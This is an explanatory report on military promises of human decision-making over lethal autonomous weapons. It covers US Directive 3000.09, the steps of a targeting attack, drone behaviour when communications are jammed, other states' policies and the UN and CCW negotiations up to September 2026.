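# Military promises of a human decision in lethal autonomous weapons, and what happens to them when communications are cut

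## What is a human decision to use a weapon, and what is communications denial?

A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that uses sensors and software to identify a target and attack it without a person controlling it by hand. This is roughly the definition in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing paper for the US Congress, though governments have not agreed on one. Militaries are interested in these weapons partly because they could keep working without a radio link. Most armed drones depend on a link to a person who watches through the drone's camera and sends commands, and in war that link often fails.

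Many armed forces say that a human will always decide when to use lethal force. A weapon that loses contact with its operator must either abandon its attack or continue without the operator. Whether continuing breaks the promise depends on which of the several decisions in an attack counts as the decision to use force.

### The steps of an attack

The U.S. Department of Defense (2018) divides an attack into six steps in the targeting manual that all the American services share. Soldiers often call this sequence the "kill chain". Allies use nearly the same sequence, and an Italian note to the targeting doctrine of NATO (2016) adds "exploit" before "assess".

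| Step | What happens | What a person can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up something that may be a target | Whether it deserves a closer look |
| Fix (identify) | Sensors establish what it is and exactly where it is | Whether this is the thing to attack |
| Track | Sensors follow it as it moves | Whether to keep watching it |
| Target (decide) | Staff check the law and the rules of engagement, estimate harm to civilians and choose a weapon | Whether to strike |
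| Engage (strike) | The order goes out and the weapon attacks | Whether to call the attack off |
| Assess | Sensors look at the damage | Whether to attack again |

Four of the decisions in an attack matter most for what follows. The earliest, authorising the mission, comes before the steps in the table. Before a planned operation, a senior commander receives a draft list of targets in order of priority and approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. Orders then go to the units. Where nobody could plan for the target, the commander instead issues guidance on priorities and acceptable risk, and people closer to the scene apply it.

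Someone first chooses the target, a particular object in a particular place. The strike is approved later, after the legal and practical checks. It can still be cancelled until shortly before impact. American doctrine allows for this, since the people running an attack are supposed to keep checking during it for changes that might affect the decision to engage.

The manual also requires that an order to engage reach whoever is carrying out the attack, and that they understand it. Losing communications is a smaller problem with a pilot in the cockpit, because the pilot makes the last two decisions on board and can still look at the target and hold fire if the radio dies. An operator sitting twenty kilometres behind a drone has to send those decisions over the link.

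In practice, these steps can overlap. One aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may perform the first five alone, with the same person choosing a target and approving the strike seconds apart. The U.S. Department of Defense advises commanders to decide as much as possible in advance for urgent, fleeting targets. Making decisions earlier is therefore an established targeting practice that predates the current debate about autonomy.

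The 2018 manual is the latest public edition. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) says Bloomberg reported on 25 June 2026 that Pentagon officials had approved a revision in April without releasing it, and that the new text envisages systems in which AI starts an action while humans monitor.

### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Public debate usually describes the human role in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the weapon can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon engages and nobody can intervene.

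The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon system, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous one is meant to attack only the individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It can still search for possible targets and point them out, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer itself through the last part of the flight (terminal guidance), as long as the operator retains the choice of target.

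The Congressional Research Service matches semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. This is a fair first guide, but an imprecise one. Under the directive, a weapon with a human on the loop is already autonomous, because it can select and engage targets unless someone stops it. Selecting a target also differs from approving the strike, so a weapon can pass the Pentagon's test for a semi-autonomous system without anyone giving final approval. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS that predates the 2023 reissue of the directive, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in US defence policy. The 2023 directive does not use it either.

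Much of the argument concerns loitering munitions, which the directive does not define separately. The term usually means a small aircraft with a built-in warhead that can circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. These weapons vary widely in how much people control them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, from July 2026, describes early versions of the American Switchblade 600 as largely piloted by people, who gave up control only for the final dive. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects and attacks enemy radars on its own, and is arguably an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition. Because it needs no communication with an operator after launch, cutting its link does not take a decision away from anyone.

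### Why one weapon can belong to two classes

Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can run the whole mission while a person supervises. But its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that once an Altius has identified a possible target, the operator makes the final decision. In Just Security's interpretation, this procedure makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. Changing the procedure could make it autonomous without any visible change to the drone.

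Whether a weapon is semi-autonomous also depends on what the operator sends it to hit. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a model of tank is not. The same weapon is therefore semi-autonomous when sent against that formation, but selects its own targets when sent to destroy any tank of that model it comes across.

Even approving a formation as the target can cause problems. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the group, and how far the commander who approved the original target would be responsible for the result.

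"Fire and forget" homing missiles raise a similar difficulty. The Pentagon counts those that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. Whether such a missile qualifies therefore depends on how the crew uses it and what other traffic is near the target. Munitions that an operator guides by hand all the way fall outside the directive. A small drone that a pilot steers into its target through a video headset would seem to fall outside it too, unless someone has added terminal guidance.

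These definitions may change. US senator Ruben Gallego noted in a letter to the Secretary of Defense that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had given the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive (Gallego 2026). No revised text appears to be public as of early December.

### How a link fails

Communications denial is any condition in which an enemy, terrain or distance stops messages passing between a weapon and its operator. An enemy usually does this by jamming, which means transmitting radio noise strong enough to drown out the control signal. Terrain matters because most small drones need a fairly clear line to the operator's antenna or to a relay, and a hill or a row of buildings can block it. Distance weakens any signal and puts more ground in the way. A drone usually descends to strike, and the lower it flies, the more likely something is to stand between it and its operator.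 A link that has held until then may therefore break in the final seconds, even if nobody is jamming it.

Loss of satellite navigation often accompanies jamming of the control link, but it is a separate failure. The drone works out its position from satellite signals, without the operator's involvement. An enemy can jam these signals or spoof them by sending false ones. The operator may still have a clear picture and full control while the drone's estimate of its position is wrong. The error becomes serious if the control link is also lost, because a weapon restricted to attacking inside a certain area can no longer reliably determine whether it is there.

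The Pentagon includes degraded communications, jamming and spoofing in its list of things that can make a weapon fail. Degraded communications can mean a total loss or an intermittent link. After a total loss, nothing passes in either direction, so the operator cannot make any decisions that were still pending. With an intermittent link, the operator keeps some control but cannot know whether the link will work when it is needed, and a command to cancel has no effect if it is sent while the link is down.

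A delayed link carries all the data, but it arrives late. If the picture takes one second to reach the operator and the reply takes another second to get back, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 60 metres between when the camera captures an image and when the command arrives, not counting the time the operator needs to think. A low-bandwidth link can't carry live video. It may carry a still photograph every few seconds, or only a short message reporting that the software has found a vehicle. The operator can still send "stop", which takes very little data, but has much less information for making the decision.

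A link can also fail in only one direction. An operator may stop receiving images but still be able to send commands, or still see the attack but be unable to control it.

### One strike, flown twice

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, reconnaissance reports a rocket launcher near a village. A commander authorises an attack on it with one loitering munition, inside a marked area and within the hour. The operator launches the munition from 15 kilometres away. It flies at 30 metres per second, so the flight takes a little over eight minutes.

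On the first flight, the link works throughout. Four kilometres out, the camera shows a launcher at the edge of a field. The operator compares it with the reconnaissance photograph, decides that they match, and marks the launcher. The onboard software keeps the marker on it while the operator checks the surroundings. At one kilometre, the operator approves the strike. With 300 metres and ten seconds to go, a tractor carrying two people pulls up beside the launcher. The operator cancels the strike, and the drone climbs away.

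The second flight is the same until the drone is two kilometres from the launcher, when the picture freezes. The commander has authorised the mission and the operator has chosen the target, but nobody has approved the strike and nobody will be able to cancel it. The drone is about 67 seconds from the launcher. In that time, a person could walk about 90 metres, or the tractor could arrive.

What happens next depends on the drone's lost-link behaviour, which someone programmed before the flight. The drone may turn for home, or circle and wait for the signal to return. In either case it does not strike without approval, and the launcher survives to fire. Or the drone may continue by terminal guidance and hit the launcher, with the tractor beside it.

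Humans did make decisions in that last case. The commander wanted this launcher destroyed, the operator picked it out, and somebody chose a setting that makes the drone continue when the link drops. But that last person was deciding about lost links in general and had never seen this field. The drone is still semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definition, since it struck only the target its operator had selected, but it fails the stricter meaning of "in the loop" because nobody approved the engagement. If the operator had given approval at three kilometres instead of one, the drone would have passed both tests and the people on the tractor would have been no safer.

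If the launcher drives behind some trees during those 67 seconds, the trackers may lose it. Under American doctrine, someone will then probably have to fix the target again and perhaps find it again. The operator does this if the link is working, but otherwise the drone must either abandon the attack or search with its own software. If the software settles on a different launcher 400 metres away, the human choice of target is lost along with the approval and the chance to cancel, and only the commander's authorisation remains.

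The official promises do not specify which of these decisions a human must make. The American standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", and The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, lists it alongside the British "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". If a promise covers only the authorisation of the mission, it can be kept even when communications are jammed. If it covers approval of the strike, or the power to cancel it, it can be kept after the link fails only if the weapon abandons the attack.

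## What has the United States military promised?

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the U.S. Department of Defense first issued in November 2012. The current version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), replaced the original in January 2023. The central rule in both versions is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

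### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

This rule requires the Pentagon to design weapons that leave room for human judgment. Other provisions require anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war and the rules of engagement. The military services must also certify that operators have had the right training. None of these provisions specifies when somebody must decide, and the glossaries of both versions do not define "appropriate".

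The word "appropriate" is deliberately vague. In a white paper for the CCW talks in Geneva in 2018, the US government described it as a flexible term, because no single level of judgment suits every situation. The appropriate level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. The argument has some merit, since a person has no time to approve each shot when a ship's gun has a few seconds to shoot down a missile, but usually has time to approve a planned strike on a building.

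Because the standard is so flexible, an outsider can't tell from it alone whether a weapon complies. One commander could decide that judgment before launch is enough for an anti-ship missile flying into heavy jamming, while another could insist on live approval for a drone over a village, and both would be applying the directive. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Senate defence bill would write the same phrase into law for attacks planned with AI, but it too leaves open what the judgment would look like.

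### Testing and the two senior reviews

The Pentagon is much more specific about testing. Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must go through verification and validation, which check that the hardware and software meet their specification and do what users need. It must then pass tests during development and under realistic operating conditions, against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. Jamming is an obvious countermeasure, so a test programme that never disrupted the control link would be hard to reconcile with this requirement.

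Testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour. After the first operational tests, they must check that later software changes have not damaged safety features, and must identify any new "operating states". Losing the link and switching to onboard control seems to be a change of operating state, so lost-link behaviour would belong in the tests even though the testing section does not mention it. For weapons that use AI, the tests must show that engineers can reprogram the software quickly.

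Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second most senior US military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

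At the first review, the officials verify that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also require a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, developers must have demonstrated that operators understand the controls and can exercise that judgment, and lawyers must have completed a full review. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, calls this a simple checklist based on rules that already existed (*Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025).

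An approved weapon may have to go through both reviews again if engineers substantially change its algorithms or intended targets, or adapt it to countermeasures the officials had not considered. A drone modified to keep attacking through heavier jamming could therefore need new approval.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 text, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 text omits that exception, but a separate paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver does not cover that requirement, the testing duties, or the central rule on human judgment.

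Outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Public examples of what the three officials have accepted as "appropriate" would make the standard much clearer.

### Which weapons are exempt?

The U.S. Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review, though the testing duties still apply to them:

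- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, with an operator supervising
- autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again with an operator supervising
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some forms of electronic attack

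The supervised weapons may choose only objects as targets, not people. The Pentagon had in mind weapons like the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 to protect ships from missiles. A sailor normally controls it directly, but can switch it to an automatic mode when too many missiles arrive at once. Horowitz notes that the Phalanx needs no senior review because it is purely defensive. Its operator is also on the same ship, so an enemy can't easily cut the operator off from the gun by jamming a radio.

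In 2023 the Pentagon widened this exemption to allow a supervised weapon to operate through a network from somewhere other than the base it protects. It also added the third exemption, for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. In both cases, the supervisor may depend on a radio link. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon by its design, which must give operators the ability to step in and stop it. A weapon with that design arguably keeps its classification, and its exemption, after jamming has cut the supervisor off. The directive contains no specific rule on what the weapon should then do. When links are lost, this gap matters more than the better-known vagueness of "appropriate".

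The military service that wants a weapon makes the first judgment about whether it is exempt. The service must document its decision and can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. Commanders in the field need specific approval to use or modify a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. For example, a unit that stopped requiring its operators to make the final decision on an Altius drone's target might have to seek senior approval, even if it did not modify the drone.

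The reviews do not apply to early research, prototypes or experiments. But the Pentagon counts a weapon as fielded once it is in operational use, even if it is officially still a prototype, so a service can't avoid the second review by using an experimental drone in combat.

### The missing clause on lost communications

In 2012 the Pentagon promised that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", semi-autonomous weapons on board or integrated with unmanned platforms would not select and engage targets that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

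The clause reserved the choice of target for a human operator, but it did not require anyone to approve the strike or remain able to cancel it. In the earlier example of the rocket launcher near a village, a drone whose picture cut out two kilometres away and which then hit the launcher while the tractor was beside it would have complied, because its operator had chosen that launcher. The drone would have broken the rule if it had lost the launcher behind some trees and attacked a different one 400 metres away.

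The promise also did not cover fully autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets anyway. It is unclear whether it covered loitering munitions, which are both munitions and unmanned aircraft. A weapon had to meet the condition to get ordinary approval, but the Pentagon could still develop one that did not if senior officials approved.

The 2023 text has no such clause. Degraded communications and jamming appear only in the glossary, as possible causes of failure. The two versions compare as follows:

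| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A semi-autonomous weapon loses its link | On an unmanned platform, it must not choose new targets, unless senior officials have approved such a design | No specific rule, but a weapon with any intended autonomous mode generally needs senior approval |
| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| A weapon can't complete the attack within those limits | It must stop or "seek" operator input | It must stop or "obtain" operator input |
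| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that the weapon works as intended | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |

The change makes little difference for a drone meant to find new targets after it has been jammed. Such a drone needs senior approval under both texts, in 2012 because it failed the condition and in 2023 because it has an autonomous mode.

The change matters more for a drone that nobody intended to be autonomous. Suppose its operator selects a tank, the link fails, the tank disappears behind a barn, and the tracking software locks onto a passing lorry. In 2012 the Pentagon required designers to prevent this. The 2023 exemption depends on whether the drone is *intended* to work autonomously, and this one is not, so it arguably still qualifies for it.

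The general duty to minimise failures still applies to the drone, but the Department of Defense qualified it in 2023. Minimising failures now means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging. This is reasonable as engineering, since a weapon that never fires is useless. It also allows officials to accept some risk of hitting the wrong target in exchange for a better chance of completing the mission, a trade the old clause did not mention.

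The definition of "target selection" also changed slightly. In 2012 it meant determining that a target "is to be engaged", which is close to a decision to strike. In 2023 it became identifying a target for engagement. An operator who has "selected" a target under the 2023 definition may have decided slightly less than one who did so under the 2012 definition.

It is unclear why the clause disappeared. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the new version was "not a major policy change", as Breaking Defense (2023) reported. In 2025 he wrote that the war in Ukraine had shown why militaries need AI-enabled weapons, since electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. That would be a motive for removing a restriction on jammed drones. But Horowitz did not mention the clause, and the drafters may have thought the new rule on autonomous modes made it unnecessary.

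### The duty to stop or ask

The strongest surviving protection is the requirement in the third row of the table. If a weapon can't complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.

The change from "seek" to "obtain" makes this duty stricter when communications fail. A jammed drone can seek input by transmitting a request that nobody receives, but it can't obtain any. Once a drone has lost its link and can't stay within its limits, it can comply only by stopping.

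Losing the link does not by itself trigger the duty, however. A drone with permission to attack inside a marked area for an hour may lose contact after ten minutes and still be within both limits. Whether it may continue depends on what the commander intended. The directive allows a commander to make live contact one of the constraints, in which case the drone must stop when contact ends, or to choose the drone because it does not need contact.

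The duty also works only if the weapon can detect that it has reached a limit, which spoofed satellite navigation can prevent. A tractor arriving beside the target breaks no limit on time or area, so it might not cause the software to stop, even though an operator who saw the picture would have reason to.

The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which apply to weapons, include a "governable" principle that requires engineers to provide the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a weapon that nobody can communicate with, unless the weapon can detect its own errors. Horowitz evidently reads the directive less strictly, since he counts a commander's decision before launch as human judgment even if no one can overrule the missile afterwards.

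### Is a human "always in the loop"?

American officials have described the directive in incompatible ways. Horowitz wrote in May 2025 that it does not require a human in the loop, and that its drafters left that phrase out on purpose. In June 2026, after the president had ordered a revision, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

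The text supports Horowitz. It sets out how an autonomous weapon can gain approval, which would be pointless if a person had to approve every engagement. The exemptions for supervised weapons would also make little sense, because their operators watch and intervene rather than approve each shot. Horowitz has a stake in the argument, since he wants the Pentagon to adopt autonomous weapons faster and thinks a belief in non-existent rules is slowing it down, but anyone can check this point in the document.

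The official may have been using "in the loop" more loosely. Horowitz points out that the phrase can refer to a single engagement or a whole operation, and that a whole operation always has a human in the loop because somebody authorises it and is responsible for it. The official also spoke of keeping a human in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and placed responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. On that reading the statement may be accurate, but it would remain accurate even if a drone lost contact with its operator an hour after the commander's authorisation and attacked without anyone watching. Most people probably wouldn't take the statement to allow that.

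An official has promised more than the policy requires on at least one other occasion. Horowitz recalls a senior Air Force official speaking of a commitment to "meaningful human control", a phrase the US government has consistently opposed because it implies closer supervision than many existing guided weapons receive. Horowitz would drop the language of loops and speak instead of human responsibility for the use of force. That would describe American policy more accurately, but it would also make clear that the policy does not guarantee a human decision at the moment of attack.

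### The nuclear exception

In the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, its statement of nuclear policy, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" in all cases for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The United States avoids making this promise for other weapons.

This wording identifies the decisions it covers and, unlike "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not vary with the weapon or the situation. It still does not mean human control until impact, since nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

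It is unclear whether the promise still stands. Horowitz treated it as current policy in May 2025, several months into President Trump's second term. The Biden administration had repeated it in 2024, in a framework on AI that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinds that memorandum and its associated guidance, so the 2024 restatement no longer has force. NSPM-11 does not mention the 2022 review, so the original promise may survive. But a posture review is policy rather than law, and a new administration can replace it.

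### The overdue update

NSPM-11 also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, a deadline that passed on 3 September. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. Until now it has had to review its directives only once a decade.

Three months after the deadline, no updated directive appears to be public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, describes plans for a new headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes by October 2027, but does not mention a new version of the directive. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, as it reportedly did with its revised targeting manual. NSPM-11 also calls for a classified annex, so some of the new policy on military AI may never be public. For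 now, the 2023 text is the latest version outsiders can use to judge the Pentagon's conduct.

It is therefore impossible to establish what the update changes, or will change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for a definition broad enough to treat a kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. Senator Gallego is more worried about what the Pentagon might remove. In the letter described in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he credited the current directive with keeping weapons within geographical limits and allowing people to terminate their use. He warned that weakening these safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that enemies might trigger such incidents by manipulating weapons fielded in haste. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons.

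The memorandum could support either looser or stricter rules on lost links. Trump wants to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or faster reviews. But the White House also requires military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. Nobody can monitor or correct a drone that is out of contact. If the Pentagon copied that definition into the directive and applied it throughout an attack, the new rule would be stricter than anything in the 2023 text.

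However, the same paragraph also requires AI to be "robust", which includes maintaining performance outside the conditions its makers intended it for. That suggests a jammed drone should continue its attack. The memorandum does not resolve this conflict or mention human judgment. It calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, but a commander who gave an order before launch could argue that a drone still carrying it out without a link was respecting that chain.

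## What have other militaries promised, and what have states agreed?

Several other governments have promised to keep people involved when their forces use lethal weapons. Most are no more specific than the Pentagon about when a person must make the decision. Their promises are mainly policies or diplomatic positions, which a government can change at will. The law of war binds all of them, but it does not explicitly require a person to approve each attack.

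| | Who must decide | When | Does the promise bind? | What if the link fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | People whose involvement suits the context | During the attack, or earlier by setting the weapon's limits | Ministry policy, with an internal directive for staff | No specific rule |
| NATO | People with clear responsibility | No fixed point | Political commitment | No specific rule, but members must be able to deactivate a system that misbehaves |
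| France | Military commanders | Before the attack, by setting the mission's rules and limits | Ministerial policy | An early definition of full autonomy refers to the absence of a link |
| Australia | Designers, testers, commanders and operators | At many stages, from design to attack | Description of national practice | No specific rule |
| China | People who can suspend the weapon | At any time during use | Diplomatic position | No specific rule, but an "acceptable" weapon must stay stoppable |
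| Russia | People, in whatever way each state chooses | Each state chooses | Diplomatic position | No specific rule |
| Israel | People who design, approve and employ the weapon | Before use can be enough | Diplomatic position | No specific rule |
| India | People, who stay responsible for the decision to use a weapon | No fixed point | Non-binding principles agreed in the CCW | No specific rule |
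| Ukraine | No clear national rule | No fixed point | Non-binding international declaration | No specific rule |

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence's June 2022 policy on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean a person supervising in real time or setting the weapon's operating limits in advance. The ministry also warned that real-time supervision could sometimes limit a weapon's performance unnecessarily. In the earlier rocket-launcher example, a drone that carried on after losing its link could comply with this policy if someone had set suitable limits before launch.

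JSP 936, an internal directive from November 2024, turns the ministry's AI principles into duties for its staff. It requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to assess the ethical risks of their projects. This makes the British promise firmer than a minister's speech. But the ministry can rewrite the directive, and outsiders have no obvious way to enforce it.

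NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. Members promised to use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to keep humans clearly responsible. Under the principle of "governability", they must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. This principle, like the similar American one, is hard to apply to a drone that is out of contact. NATO owns few weapons, so the effect of the principles depends mainly on how its members apply them.

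France's defence minister, Florence Parly, promised in 2019 that the country would never leave decisions over life and death to a machine acting fully autonomously and beyond human control. Two years later the ministry's ethics committee advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons but to allow "partially autonomous" ones. Commanders would set the rules and limits of each mission for these weapons but would not have to approve each strike.

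In 2019, Australia described its approach to CCW members as a "system of control" with many layers, including design, testing, legal review, training and targeting rules. Israel has argued in Geneva that people exercise judgment when they develop, approve and decide to use a weapon, which then acts as they programmed it to. Both arguments have some force, since a badly tested drone is dangerous even with an attentive operator. But neither gives much weight to what a person learns after launch, such as that a tractor has pulled up beside the launcher, which the people who designed, tested or authorised the drone could not have seen.

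At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said that human control was important for complying with the law of war, but that states should decide its forms and methods, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that standard, a state could count an order given an hour before impact as human control.

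India and Ukraine have individually promised less. In 2019, India and other CCW members adopted eleven guiding principles, under which humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. Ukraine has endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI, but has strong reasons not to limit itself while Russia is jamming its drones. Mykhailo Fedorov, then its minister for digital transformation, told the Associated Press in January 2023 that fully autonomous killer drones were a "logical and inevitable next step".

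### How definitions exclude existing weapons

A government can oppose "fully autonomous" weapons while giving up little if it defines them narrowly. In a 2017 doctrine publication, Britain's Ministry of Defence defined an autonomous system as one capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction. No weapon of the time could do this, so a promise not to develop autonomous weapons ruled out nothing the armed forces could have bought. In 2018, a House of Lords committee criticised the definition for differing from those of other governments. The 2022 policy put more emphasis on human involvement, but the ministry still says it does not intend to develop "fully autonomous" weapons.

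China's definition is the best known. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and listed five characteristics:

- they are lethal
- no human intervenes or has control at any point while they carry out their task
- nobody can stop them once they have started
- they kill indiscriminately
- they learn by themselves, in ways that go beyond what humans expect

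On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as "unacceptable". Hardly any military would want such a weapon, and using one that kills indiscriminately would already be illegal. "Acceptable" weapons can be highly autonomous, as long as people keep control of them and can suspend them at any time.

A jammed drone fits neither category. Nobody can suspend it, so it fails the test for an acceptable weapon. But if its software is fixed and it is flying at a single military vehicle, it is neither learning nor indiscriminate, so it isn't unacceptable either. China could argue that a drone passes the test if people can stop it under normal conditions. That would keep most of its drones in the acceptable category, but the requirement that people can stop a drone would no longer apply when the link fails.

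France has come closer than most states to including communications in its definition of autonomy. In a 2016 paper for the CCW, it described full autonomy as a total absence of human supervision, with no communication or control link to the chain of command. Taken literally, this could cover a drone whose link has been jammed, though France seems to have meant weapons designed to operate without one. The ethics committee's 2021 definition is narrower, because it requires that a fully autonomous weapon be able to change its own operating rules beyond the framework its commanders set, and to act without their assessing the situation. A jammed drone that follows its programmed lost-link behaviour does not change its rules.

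Russia has defined lethal autonomous weapons in CCW papers as unmanned technical means "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without any involvement of an operator. Ordnance includes munitions, so Russia could argue that a loitering munition is not an autonomous weapon, however it finds its target.

A state could sign a ban using any of these four definitions and still keep the Israeli Harpy, a weapon that hunts radars without an operator. The French committee's definition requires a weapon to be able to rewrite its own rules, China's requires it to learn beyond human expectations, and another requires it to understand a commander's intent. The Harpy can do none of these. The Russian definition arguably excludes it too, because it is a munition.

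Some of the reasons for a narrow definition are legitimate. A very broad definition could cover homing missiles and defensive guns like the Phalanx, which have caused little controversy. Governments can also reasonably want to ban only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. But a ban this narrow would not apply to an ordinary attack drone, so it would not settle what the drone should do when it loses contact with its operator.

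### The Political Declaration and the UN votes

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including the United Kingdom, France, Australia, Israel and Ukraine, but China, Russia and India have not.

The declaration is not binding. Its endorsers agree that senior officials should oversee high-consequence uses of military AI, that engineers should test each system throughout its life, and that personnel should take appropriate care. Endorsers should also build in safeguards against unintended behaviour, like NATO's. None of this requires a human to approve an attack. A drone that keeps going after losing its communications link may be behaving as its makers intended, in which case those safeguards would not apply.

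An early version of the declaration, a voluntary text on AI in general, included a commitment to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was its clearest promise of a human decision, but the United States removed it before the November version.

The UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions. Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against. India objected largely because it wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The resulting report, the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), summarizes their submissions on definitions, risks and next steps. A second resolution passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3.

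The United States supported both resolutions. In November 2025 it voted against the next one in the assembly's disarmament committee, alongside Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea, while 156 states voted in favour. These resolutions can't create law. They show that supporters of new rules have a large majority when governments vote, but the CCW does not make decisions by voting.

### How the CCW text took shape

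The CCW is a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. It has 128 member states, and any one of them can block a decision. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draw up elements of an "instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, without saying whether it would be a binding treaty. The group met for 30 days over the next three years and worked from a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept revising.

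In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 states that the draft was a "sufficient basis for negotiations", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The states said they were ready to negotiate within the CCW, but did not specify that the result had to be legally binding.

Stop Killer Robots' *Will states take the next step in 2026?* reports that Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria joined them that November. By August 2026 the group had grown to more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the CCW's 128 members.

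ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported in March 2026 that Russia and the United States were among those opposing a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law was enough. In den Bosch explained the other side's argument that the law of war places obligations on states and people, and that machines that attack by themselves may create gaps in accountability. By then he was already saying that states would realistically miss the UN secretary-general's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement.

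### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report contains the most detailed account of human control that all the major military powers in the CCW have accepted. It is not a treaty, as several delegations stressed.

#### The definition

Under the report's definition, a lethal autonomous weapon system consists of at least one weapon and the technological components that work with it. Together they can identify a target, choose it and attack it, causing loss of life, with no human operator stepping in. This definition is much broader than the Chinese, French and Russian ones because it doesn't require the weapon to learn, rewrite its rules or be impossible to stop.

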